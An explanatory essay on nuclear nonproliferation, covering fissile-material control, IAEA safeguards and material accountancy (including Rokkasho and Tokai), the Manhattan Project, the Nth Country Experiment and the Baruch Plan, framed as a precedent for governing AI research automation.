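# Control of fissile material in nuclear nonproliferation, and whether AI research automation has an equivalent

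## What a nuclear weapon needs and how its spread is controlled

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to states that do not have them. Most of the practical work goes into controlling fissile material, meaning plutonium or uranium enriched in the isotope U-235. Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, so a state without it cannot build one, however good its physicists are. Treaties, inspections and export rules therefore focus on the plants that make this material.

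Nuclear weapons have spread slowly. Nine states have them, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026): the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Pakistan, India, Israel and North Korea. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* reports that President John F. Kennedy worried in 1963 that there would be 15 to 20 nuclear powers by 1975. It also counts at least 15 other countries that seriously considered building the weapons and decided against it. That count does not separate governments that no longer wanted the weapons from those that could not get the material.

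AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research, including writing code, running experiments, and proposing and testing methods. If AI systems come to improve their own successors with little human help, governments may want a way to slow the process or at least monitor it, and the control of fissile material is an obvious precedent to consider. Whether the precedent fits depends on which properties of uranium and plutonium let outsiders control them.

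### Two routes to the material

When a neutron hits the nucleus of a heavy atom, the nucleus can split, a process called fission. Fission releases energy and a few more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If enough of them do, the reaction sustains itself, steadily in a reactor and in a tiny fraction of a second in a bomb. Few kinds of atom are suitable. Atoms of an element all have the same number of protons but can have different numbers of neutrons, and these variants are called isotopes. Neutrons of any speed can split the uranium isotope U-235. U-238, which has three more neutrons, needs a fast one and cannot sustain a chain reaction alone. Natural uranium is about 0.7% U-235 and 99.3% U-238, according to the 2022 safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants around the world. Nobody can make a weapon from uranium with so little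 U-235.

Enrichment raises the share of U-235 in uranium. U-235 and U-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants have to separate them by mass, which differs by a little over 1%. Almost all plants now do this with gas centrifuges. Uranium with 20% or more U-235 is highly enriched uranium (HEU), and anything below that is low-enriched uranium (LEU). Most power reactors use LEU of 3 to 5%, while "weapons-grade" usually means about 90%.

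Most of the U-238 that must be removed to reach 90% enrichment is already gone by the time uranium is fit for a power station. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are U-235. Removing about 825 atoms of U-238 raises the U-235 share to 4%, removing another 140 raises it to 20%, and removing a further 27 or so raises it to 90%. Real plants also lose some U-235, which this calculation ignores.

The other route goes through plutonium, which occurs in nature only in traces. It forms inside any reactor that burns ordinary uranium fuel: a U-238 nucleus captures a neutron and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239, which is fissile. The spent fuel then contains plutonium, leftover uranium and intensely radioactive fission products. Reprocessing is the step that separates them. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so chemistry works here, although operators have to carry it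 out from behind heavy shielding. (A third material, uranium-233, comes from irradiating thorium. The IAEA treats it as equally usable, but no state has based an arsenal on it.)

Both routes use technology that the civil nuclear industry also uses. A country with an ambitious power programme may convert uranium to a gas, enrich it, make fuel, burn the fuel in a reactor and reprocess the spent fuel to reuse its plutonium in mixed-oxide fuel. These are civil activities, but every plant involved could also contribute to a weapons programme. The everyday output of a reprocessing plant is closer to weapons use than that of an enrichment plant. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel produces LEU, which would need further enrichment for use in a bomb. A reprocessing plant produces separated plutonium, which the IAEA classes as "direct use material" regardless of its intended use.

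### The bargain of 1968

Many governments wanted a nuclear industry, so the Nonproliferation Treaty makes a trade between two classes of state instead of taking the simpler course of banning the plants. It opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. They promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help anyone else make them, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The agency uses safeguards to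 check that the material stays in peaceful use.

In return, Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge. Reuters' *Factbox-What is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) gives the treaty's objective as halting the spread of "nuclear weapons-making capability", but the operative articles are narrower and forbid only the weapon, not enrichment or reprocessing. A member without weapons can therefore lawfully own enrichment and reprocessing plants, and even a stock of HEU or separated plutonium, as long as it keeps the material under safeguards and out of weapons. This gap caused much of the trouble in later decades.

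Article III of the treaty lets members export nuclear material, and equipment specially designed to produce it, to states without nuclear weapons only under safeguards. Supplier states later based their export rules on this condition. Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

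The members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, but they now struggle to agree about it. The May 2026 review conference deadlocked over Iran, and Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also deadlocked, each over a single regional issue. The treaty's obligations and inspections continue despite these deadlocks.

### What inspectors may look at

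A state that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the template for these agreements. They cover all uranium, thorium and plutonium in all peaceful nuclear activities under the state's control, except mining and ore processing. The full procedures begin once the material is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel.

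The stated objective of safeguards is "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons "or for purposes unknown", along with deterrence through the risk of early detection. Because the objective covers unknown purposes, the agency can treat unexplained missing material as a finding without having to prove that anyone is building a bomb.

The main tool is material accountancy: measuring what enters, leaves and remains in a plant and checking that the sum closes. Cameras and seals back it up. Inspectors may examine records, take their own measurements and check the plant's instruments. But the template also protects the state, and it does so in some detail:

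- On routine inspections, inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" and see only the records the agreement requires.
- They give at least 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and generally a week elsewhere, though the agency may make some routine visits unannounced.
- The ceiling on routine inspection allows 50 inspector-days a year for each reactor.
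- The state can object to an individual inspector, and the agency then has to propose someone else.

If the agency wants to go further, it can seek a special inspection, which starts with consultations and ordinarily needs the state's agreement. If the state refuses, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors can call for urgent action. This system is suited to detecting diversion from declared plants but poorly suited to finding secret ones. The IAEA holds that the agreement covers all the material a state should have declared, whether or not it did, but inspectors with access mainly to declared sites had little chance of finding undeclared material. The Additional Protocol of 1997 therefore gave inspectors more information and broader access.

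Inspectors have no power to seize material or shut a plant, and the template bars them from operating equipment themselves. If the Board finds that the agency cannot verify that nothing has gone missing, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, and governments then decide what to do. In practice, control at this level mostly means giving other states information early enough for them to act.

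The IAEA verifies safeguards agreements across the world on a small budget. It counted 191 states with agreements in force on 30 June 2025, though some of these agreements are narrower than others. India, Pakistan and Israel accept safeguards only on specified items, and the five recognised weapon states choose which facilities to offer. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Around 2020 it had about 270 inspectors and 148 million euros a year for verification, according to the U.S. Department of Energy booklet, which compares that budget with the more than $5 billion that the New York City police spend.

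### How much material, and how long it takes

Planning an inspection requires numerical definitions of "significant" and "timely". The IAEA's significant quantity (SQ) is the approximate amount of material for which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive device. The current values are listed below.

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium (less than 80% Pu-238) | 8 kg of plutonium |
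| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| HEU (20% U-235 or more) | 25 kg of U-235 |
| Uranium below 20% U-235 | 75 kg of U-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

Inspectors aim to be able to conclude that no one has diverted one SQ or more from a given plant over an accounting period. The SQ allows for losses in processing, and the IAEA warns against confusing it with a critical mass, the least material that can sustain a chain reaction. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that it is also not the minimum needed for a bomb, though people tend to read it that way. The U.S. Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore estimates that adopting 4 kg would require about twice as many inspections, which member states would have to pay for, so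 any change is politically charged. The 8 kg figure therefore reflects budgets as well as physics, and it would be unwise to treat it as a safe threshold.

The other number, conversion time, is the time needed to turn a given form of material into the finished metal components of a weapon. The agency uses it to decide how often to check. The right-hand column below gives the resulting detection goals, as the U.S. Department of Energy lists them.

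| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, HEU or U-233 as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same as oxides or other pure compounds, unirradiated mixtures, or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same inside spent fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% U-235; thorium | 3–12 months | 12 months (uranium) |

These are fast cases, which assume that the state already has every plant it needs, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested all the other parts of the weapon. They leave out transport and final assembly. Even so, a state that took metal (the top row) the day after an inspection could in principle finish the components some weeks before the next scheduled check. Safeguards on metal therefore have to rely more on cameras, seals and the fear of getting caught.

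The conversion times also explain why enrichment and reprocessing get so much attention. A state with only LEU or spent fuel is months away from weapon components, but once it has HEU or separated plutonium, it is weeks away at most.

### Seven questions to ask of any technology

Two terms help in comparing nuclear weapons with other fields. An *enabling capacity* is an ability, or a stock of something, that brings a dangerous capability within reach without being that capability. A working enrichment plant is an example. A *chokepoint* is an input that every route to the dangerous capability requires and that outsiders can restrict or monitor. Fissile material is a chokepoint because both the uranium and plutonium routes to a weapon require it, whereas enrichment plants are not, because a state can use plutonium instead. AI research automation would be an enabling capacity, and it may or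 may not have a chokepoint. The usual candidate is the specialised chips that AI systems run on.

Seven properties determine how well an input works as a chokepoint. Each has a test that applies to any input, including uranium and chips, and a "yes" means the input is easier to control.

| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| Necessity | Does every route to the dangerous capability need this input? |
| Difficulty of production | Would a capable state that nobody will supply need years and a great deal of money to make the input itself? |
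| Countability | Does the input come in amounts that an inspector can measure and compare with the owner's books? |
| Detectability | Does making or using the input leave signs that outsiders can pick up without the owner's help? |
| Few suppliers | Do so few states or firms sell the input, or the equipment to make it, that they could agree on common conditions? |
| Separability from ordinary use | Can a rule block the dangerous use and leave ordinary users more or less alone? |
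| Warning time | Once outsiders notice a violation, do they have time to act before the capability exists? |

The answers to these seven questions are matters of degree, and they can change when someone finds a cheaper way to make the input. If the input isn't necessary, the other six answers hardly matter, because even perfect control of it achieves nothing. Warning time depends as much on monitoring as on the technology. If conversion takes ten days, monitors get ten days' warning only if they notice it on the first day. Even for fissile material, the answer is not a clear yes to all seven questions. It does poorly on separability because the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make weapons material, and the inspectors, seals and cameras are there largely to make up for that.

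## The Manhattan Project and the Nth Country Experiment: material was harder to get than a design

The Manhattan Project's spending by site gives a fair idea of how hard fissile material was to produce. The project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the weapons. The table gives spending to the end of 1945, using figures from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which took them from the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission.

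| Part of the project | Cost at the time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (enriched uranium) | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | $390 million | 21% |
| Special operating materials, mostly uranium | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos (weapon design) | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | $27 million | 1% |
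| Total | $1,890 million | 100% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford together cost about 21 times as much as Los Alamos. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) concludes that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. He quotes Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, telling Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Wellerstein argues that Germany failed to build a bomb because it never started an industrial programme, even though its physicists were not very far behind in their understanding.

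These figures probably overstate what a second country would have to pay. The United States wasn't sure which methods would work, so it built three kinds of enrichment plant at Oak Ridge as well as the reactors at Hanford, plus heavy water plants in case graphite did not work in those reactors. A country that already knew which methods worked could skip some of this. Money is also a poor measure of scarce talent. The $74 million for Los Alamos paid for some of the best physicists in the world, whom most governments could not have hired at any price.

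The workforce was divided even more unevenly. Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) puts its peak at 125,310, in June 1944, with a couple of thousand at most at Los Alamos. Turnover among construction workers was high (at Hanford a fifth of them left every month), so roughly half a million people, or one American in 250, worked on the project over the course of the war. The comparison between sites is rough, because the totals come from the Manhattan District's official personnel history, which leaves Los Alamos to another volume. But even if Los Alamos had employed several times Wellerstein's figure, it would still have been a small part of the total workforce.

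### Three physicists and the open literature

By 1960 four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and American analysts had begun to write about the "Nth country problem", the possibility that an unknown number of others would follow. In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed American nuclear weapons, started an experiment on one part of the problem. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory wanted to know whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could design one from unclassified information alone.

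The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, has collected what the government has released about the experiment. The laboratory picked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The physicists' task was to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" explosive force, enough that having a few would give a small nation more influence in its foreign relations.

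They could read anything in the open literature and ask for unclassified computing and technical help. They had to avoid classified information, and they could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because an experienced weapon designer's reaction in person might have revealed that they were on the right track. They still held security clearances, since American law treats any nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it.

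The laboratory had planned for the work to take one year, but it took nearly three. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966 and put the design through a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. Nobody built the device, so the laboratory assessed the design only on paper. Dobson later recalled that after their final briefing at Livermore, James Frank, the veteran designer who edited the summary report, told them the weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

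Three people working for three years is a very small effort, and even less might have been enough. The physicists admitted they could have finished much sooner with a simpler design and chose the harder one partly because it was more interesting. Two reviewers at the time said that a real government might care more about quick results.

The experiment's conditions were unusually good, however. When someone asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They had Livermore's computers and library. They also knew that a bomb was possible, which the scientists at wartime Los Alamos did not. The result covers only a basic fission weapon, because the physicists saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it. The Department of Energy still withholds the conclusions about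 how practicable the design was, so outsiders have to rely on the laboratory's statement that it would have worked.

An appendix to the experiment's summary report estimates that the reactor and processing plants for a small plutonium programme would cost about $60 million, with running costs of around $10 million a year and a staff of several hundred. It describes plutonium production as the major expense of the weapon. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory likewise listed two major technical problems for a country that wants a small stockpile, and put making the material ahead of designing the weapon.

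A bomb needs both a design and plutonium or enriched uranium, so both pass the test of necessity. The design fails the test of difficulty of production, because even if a government keeps its blueprints secret forever, a few good physicists in another country can work out their own, and the government may never find out. Those physicists couldn't produce plutonium by study alone. If the Livermore result is even roughly right, secrecy about designs can delay the spread of nuclear weapons, but lasting control has to rest on the material.

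### How much did know-how matter?

A paper design is a long way from a weapon. *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), a post on Wellerstein's blog, argues that designing a bomb on paper is nothing compared with producing the material, making the parts and putting the device together without killing yourself. After the war, many people believed that the atomic bomb had a secret that would fit on a few pieces of paper. In introducing the briefings, Frank suggested that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to transfer.

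Sociologists call this kind of skill tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and from one another and cannot fully write down. The National Security Archive cites Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's 1995 article on tacit knowledge and weapon design as the classic account, and describes design work as collective judgement, in which senior colleagues review what individuals propose. If that is right, the Nth Country Experiment stopped just where the practical difficulties begin. Inexperience would then be part of the reason nuclear weapons have spread slowly, and people who credit the control of material would be overstating its effect.

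This seems partly right, and the experiment cannot settle it, because nobody at Livermore tried to build anything. But much of that know-how is about making the material. Wellerstein lists the "really hard stuff" in the Manhattan Project as chemistry, metallurgy, engineering and the construction of the huge production plants. The physics was comparatively easy to learn, and physicists around the world knew a good deal of it before 1945. To that extent the two explanations are compatible, because scarce know-how is one reason fissile material is hard to produce.

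The Soviet Union is the best available test, since it had both spies and a strong motive. Klaus Fuchs, a scientist in the British team on the Manhattan Project, passed information to Moscow, and Stalin decided to copy the American process. Yet *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that in 1946 the Soviet programme was struggling to build its first experimental reactor and to separate uranium on a large scale. Both were problems of material. Wellerstein has seen estimates that the Soviet bomb took about 600,000 people, close to the American total. The stolen information may well have shortened the Soviet industrial effort, but it did not remove the need for it.

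The same case shows that a lack of know-how was an unreliable barrier to a determined great power. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1948 that the Soviet Union did not have enough precision industry, technical skill or scientists to come close to the American achievement. The Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949, surprising most American intelligence and military planners. Groves had also counted on a Soviet shortage of good uranium ore, and the United States had secretly tried to monopolise the world's high-grade deposits, but this did not stop the Soviet programme either. Controlling material is no guarantee against a country with its own ore, a huge workforce and a government willing to pay.

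Still, outsiders can monitor material more easily than experience. They can weigh plutonium and look for the plants that make it, but they cannot measure a country's experience and may not notice when it has acquired enough. Experience also moves with the people who have it. Inspectors therefore do better to assume that a state is competent, as the IAEA does in its conversion times. This makes know-how a poor chokepoint, although the need for it is a real obstacle for a bomb-maker with stolen drawings. It is much less of an obstacle for a thief with a copy of an AI model's weights, who needs only suitable computers to run the model.

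### The plan to own the world's uranium

An American panel had decided to base control on material eighteen years before the Livermore experiment began. In January 1946 Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson chaired a committee on the international control of atomic energy, which gave the work to five consultants under David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Oppenheimer was their physicist. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, set out the result.

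The consultants assumed that the American monopoly would end, probably within five to twenty years. Acheson's committee roughly estimated that if a well-equipped country could build atomic weapons in five years, telling it the theory needed to discuss the plan might save it as much as a year. The consultants were less sure that this would save significant time, and thought that even a country with all the theory would need a major programme "surely lasting many years".

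The Acheson-Lilienthal Report treated uranium as a firmer basis for control than secrecy. It argued that control would be vastly more difficult if anyone could release atomic energy from clay or iron. But uranium is necessary for weapons because it is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, and thorium is useful for weapons only to someone who already has a fair amount of uranium.

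They first considered letting countries run their own nuclear industries under inspection, but unanimously gave up the idea. Peaceful and military work were nearly identical for much of their course, so inspectors would have to judge intentions. They cited an estimate that a single large enrichment plant of the wartime type would need 300 inspectors, more than the IAEA had for the whole world around 2020. Few able people would want the job. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, and could not search effectively for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

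They proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should do all the dangerous work itself. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium and run the mines and refineries. It would also own the enrichment plants, the reactors that produced plutonium and the plants that separated it, and only it would do research on atomic explosives. With a licence and fuel leased from the authority, states and firms could run research reactors, reactors that made isotopes for medicine and industry, and some power reactors. Most other research would stay in national and private hands.

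Ownership by the authority would make violations much easier to recognise. If a country may mine uranium for its power stations, an inspector who finds a mine still has to work out where the ore is going. If only the authority may mine, any other mine is a violation, whatever its operators say it is for. The same goes for an enrichment plant or a plutonium reactor. Barnard and colleagues also estimated that if a state seized the fuel of a licensed power reactor, other countries would have two or three years' warning before it could make a few weapons from it. The authority would spread its own plants among the powers, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would still have plants on theirs.

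Several of the technical assumptions were wrong. The leased fuel was to be "denatured", or made unusable for weapons without difficult purification, but Zaidi and Dafoe note that this is not technically possible in the way people then believed. Uranium was also less rare than the consultants hoped. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) recounts that by the 1950s prospectors had found so much ore that controlling the mines was no longer workable. Control therefore had to work at the enrichment and reprocessing plants. The consultants expected enrichment plants to remain enormous but added that this was "not a law of nature", and the gas centrifuge later made smaller plants possible.

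### Why the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, to negotiate. Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. It kept the international authority but added punishments for violators that no Security Council member could veto. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, it also left mining and refining to private industry and began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States gave up little in the early stages. The Soviet Union would thus have revealed one of the few things the Americans did not know, and the United States could then have left the agreement and kept its bombs.

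Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, then discuss controls, and the veto would remain. The United States refused to disarm in exchange for only a promise. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes the next six months as a debate in name only. At the end of December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council, the vote had no effect.

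The plan would probably have failed even without Baruch's changes, although Summerscales says the Soviets were cautiously interested in the original report. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko, forty years later, as certain that Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was overdetermined. They note that any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where the Soviet plants were, and so what to bomb in a preventive attack, a problem that better drafting would not have removed.

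The plan failed because the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the weapon, or at least would not be the one without it, so its failure is not evidence against controlling uranium. Later schemes still focused on material but dropped international ownership. The IAEA, founded in 1957, was much weaker than the authority proposed in 1946, and the Nonproliferation Treaty left enrichment and reprocessing plants in national hands, under inspection. Lilienthal's consultants had seen "no prospect of security" in an arrangement close to this one.

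## Japan's plutonium plants: counting material and the limits of measurement

Japan is the hardest test of letting countries run their own reprocessing plants under inspection, because no other country without nuclear weapons has set out to reprocess spent fuel on such a scale. It began separating plutonium at Tokai, north-east of Tokyo, in 1977, and is building a much larger plant at Rokkasho, in the far north of Honshu. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, described Rokkasho as the only large commercial reprocessing plant under IAEA safeguards.

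Plutonium is hard to account for at Rokkasho's scale, even though it can be weighed and instruments can detect its radiation. The IAEA aims to notice if 8 kg, one significant quantity (SQ), goes missing, and the plant would handle more than seven tonnes a year.

### How the books work

In material accountancy, the operator and the IAEA first divide the plant into material balance areas, drawn so that the operator can measure whatever enters or leaves each area and, from time to time, everything inside it. In a reprocessing plant, the spent fuel pool might be one area, the chemical process another and the store of finished plutonium a third.

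Each area has key measurement points, where the material is in a measurable form. The most important one in a reprocessing plant is the input accountancy tank. Machines chop up the spent fuel, nitric acid dissolves it, and the solution flows into this tank, where the operator weighs it and takes samples. Until then, the only figure for the amount of plutonium in the fuel is the reactor owner's estimate, based on the fuel's history in the reactor.

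The operator records every receipt and shipment, including plutonium thrown away in waste. The last measured inventory, plus receipts and minus shipments, gives the book inventory, which is what should be in the area. Usually once a year, the operator cleans out the equipment and measures what is actually there. This is the physical inventory. The operator then closes the balance:

**MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory**

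MUF stands for material unaccounted for. If an area starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 900 kg, ships 880 kg and ends with 214 kg, its MUF is 6 kg.

Inspectors check these figures by comparing the operator's records with the state's reports and measuring a random sample of containers themselves. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives a formula for the sample size. If a store holds 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, 8 kg would fill four cans. To have a 90% chance of picking at least one of any four empty cans, inspectors have to measure 44.

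### Why MUF is never exactly zero

At some plants, the difference between the records and the inspectors' count should be zero. A power reactor keeps its fuel in sealed assemblies with serial numbers, so inspectors can count them, and any difference points to a mistake or diversion. The IAEA calls such a plant an item facility. Computer chips would also be items in this sense. A reprocessing plant is a bulk facility, where plutonium moves through tanks and pipes as a liquid and comes out as a powder. Inspectors have to measure this plutonium because they can't count it, and every measurement has some error.

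Some of the error is random, with each measurement coming out a little high or a little low, and averaging repeated measurements reduces it. Averaging doesn't reduce systematic error, such as that from a scale that always reads slightly heavy. Some plutonium also ends up where it is hard to measure. Powder sticks to equipment and settles into cracks, and the industry calls this trapped material holdup. Some plutonium stays on the hulls, the chopped-up metal tubes that held the fuel, and some goes into liquid waste.

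MUF can therefore be positive or negative even when no material has been diverted, and an operator who reported exactly zero every year would probably arouse suspicion. The IAEA publishes the uncertainty it expects in closing the material balance at different kinds of plant: 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel, 1% for plutonium at a reprocessing plant, 4% for separate stores of scrap and 25% for waste. These values date from the 1970s. The 1% for reprocessing was the same in 1990, in 2001 and in the 2022 glossary.

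### Where to set the alarm

Suppose the operator of a large plant closes the balance and finds 50 kg unaccounted for. Whether that matters depends on how much error the measurements alone could have produced. The usual measure of that error is the standard deviation, σ. If nothing has gone missing, MUF will fall within one σ of zero about two-thirds of the time, and within two σ about 95% of the time.

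The IAEA has to choose a threshold above which it treats MUF as significant and investigates. A lower threshold lets it catch smaller losses, but it will also more often investigate a state that has done nothing wrong. It can reduce both missed losses and false alarms only by measuring the material more accurately.

The agency's advisers settled in the 1970s on a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection probability of 90 to 95%. To keep false alarms at 5%, the threshold has to be 1.645σ. A loss of exactly that size would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the loss has to be another 1.645σ above the threshold. The two add up to 3.29σ, and σ is the relative uncertainty multiplied by the amount of plutonium that passes through between inventories:

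**Detectable loss = 3.29 × relative uncertainty × throughput**

Lyman argues that the world should accept more false alarms than this. People have put up with intrusive airport searches since the September 2001 attacks, and Lyman thinks plutonium deserves at least as much caution. The argument has some merit, but a false alarm at a plutonium plant has far more serious consequences than an unnecessary airport search. It can shut the plant for months and suggest that a government may be making a bomb. The IAEA seems to have moved toward accepting fewer false alarms, since its glossary now lists 1% as a typical rate.

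### The Rokkasho calculation

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied the formula to Rokkasho in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington research group. Lyman reports his result, a detectable loss of 246 kg of plutonium, assuming an uncertainty of 1% and one inventory a year. Rokkasho is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, and spent fuel is roughly 1% plutonium. Miller's result implies a throughput of about 7,480 kg of plutonium a year. At that throughput, σ is about 75 kg, and the detectable loss is 3.29 × 0.01 × 7,480, or 246 kg.

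That is about 30 significant quantities, against a goal of one. A loss of 123 kg would still set off the alarm half the time. But the chance of an alarm after a loss of 8 kg is about 6%, compared with 5% when nothing is missing, so a yearly balance gives practically no information about a loss that small. At the 1% false-alarm rate, the reliably detectable loss rises to almost 300 kg.

The shortfall comes from the size of the plant. Measurement error grows with the amount of plutonium going through, but one SQ is always 8 kg. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, puts the unexplained difference at reprocessing plants at between 0.5% and 1% of throughput. A pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of fuel a year would accumulate an unexplained difference of between half an SQ and one SQ in a year, and a plant of Rokkasho's size would do so in about a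 month.

According to Lyman, the IAEA accepted that large plants could not meet the goal of one SQ, and for a time it used a looser standard based on what instruments could then detect. By 1991 the agency had dropped that standard from its criteria. Some people saw this as a tightening of the rules, but Lyman suspects that it also hid an embarrassing number.

### Checking more often or measuring better

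More precise measurement would lower the detectable loss, as would more frequent inventories, which reduce the throughput in each period. The table applies the formula to Rokkasho. The last column gives the chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the tests are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Time between inventories | Detectable loss, 1% uncertainty | Detectable loss, 0.5% uncertainty | Chance of a false alarm in a year |
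|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 246 kg (31 SQ) | 123 kg (15 SQ) | 5% |
| Three months | 62 kg (8 SQ) | 31 kg (4 SQ) | 19% |
| One month | 21 kg (2.6 SQ) | 10 kg (1.3 SQ) | 46% |
| One week | 4.7 kg (0.6 SQ) | 2.4 kg (0.3 SQ) | 93% |

Better instruments alone would not be enough. To detect the loss of one SQ with yearly inventories, Rokkasho would need an uncertainty of about 0.03%, thirty times lower than the IAEA expects. In theory, weekly inventories would detect such a loss, and Miller reached the same conclusion for the sudden removal of one SQ. But a physical inventory at a large plant takes about a week, including preparation and clean-out, so weekly inventories would leave no time for production.

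The table also makes short periods look better than they are. The formula leaves out the error in measuring the inventory, which does not shrink when the period does, and it covers only plutonium that disappears within a single period. If 8 kg went missing evenly over a year, only about 0.15 kg would go each week, and inspectors would have to add up the weekly results to detect the loss. The smallest loss they could detect over the year would be about 34 kg if all the errors were random, because random errors partly cancel, and 246 kg again if they were all systematic, because systematic errors add up. A real plant falls between the two, probably nearer the higher figure, because random errors over a year's worth of batches would largely have cancelled already.

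### Tokai's fuel plant: 69 kg in the gloveboxes

The first big discrepancy in Japan arose from holdup, which is material that stays in a plant's equipment. The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai made mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides. Workers made it in gloveboxes, which are sealed cabinets with built-in gloves. Soon after the plant opened in 1988, its operator, PNC, noticed that an unusual amount of powder was staying in the equipment. PNC and specialists from Los Alamos designed a system to measure the powder in place from its radiation, with an overall uncertainty of about 15%.

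By 1994 the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg of plutonium. Most or all of it was probably in the gloveboxes. But a 15% measurement error on 69 kg is more than 10 kg, so even if the IAEA had measured all of it there, it could not have ruled out that one SQ had gone elsewhere. The agency wanted PNC to cut the gloveboxes open, remove the powder and analyse it chemically. PNC refused, and the dispute stayed private until the Nuclear Control Institute made it public in 1994.

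PNC then shut the plant, cleaned out the gloveboxes and replaced them, at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that MUF was below 10 kg. Before then, the IAEA knew how much material was unaccounted for but for years could not make PNC explain it. Lyman points out that PNC's announcement came more than two years after the affair became public, while the IAEA's goal for detecting a diversion of separated plutonium is one month.

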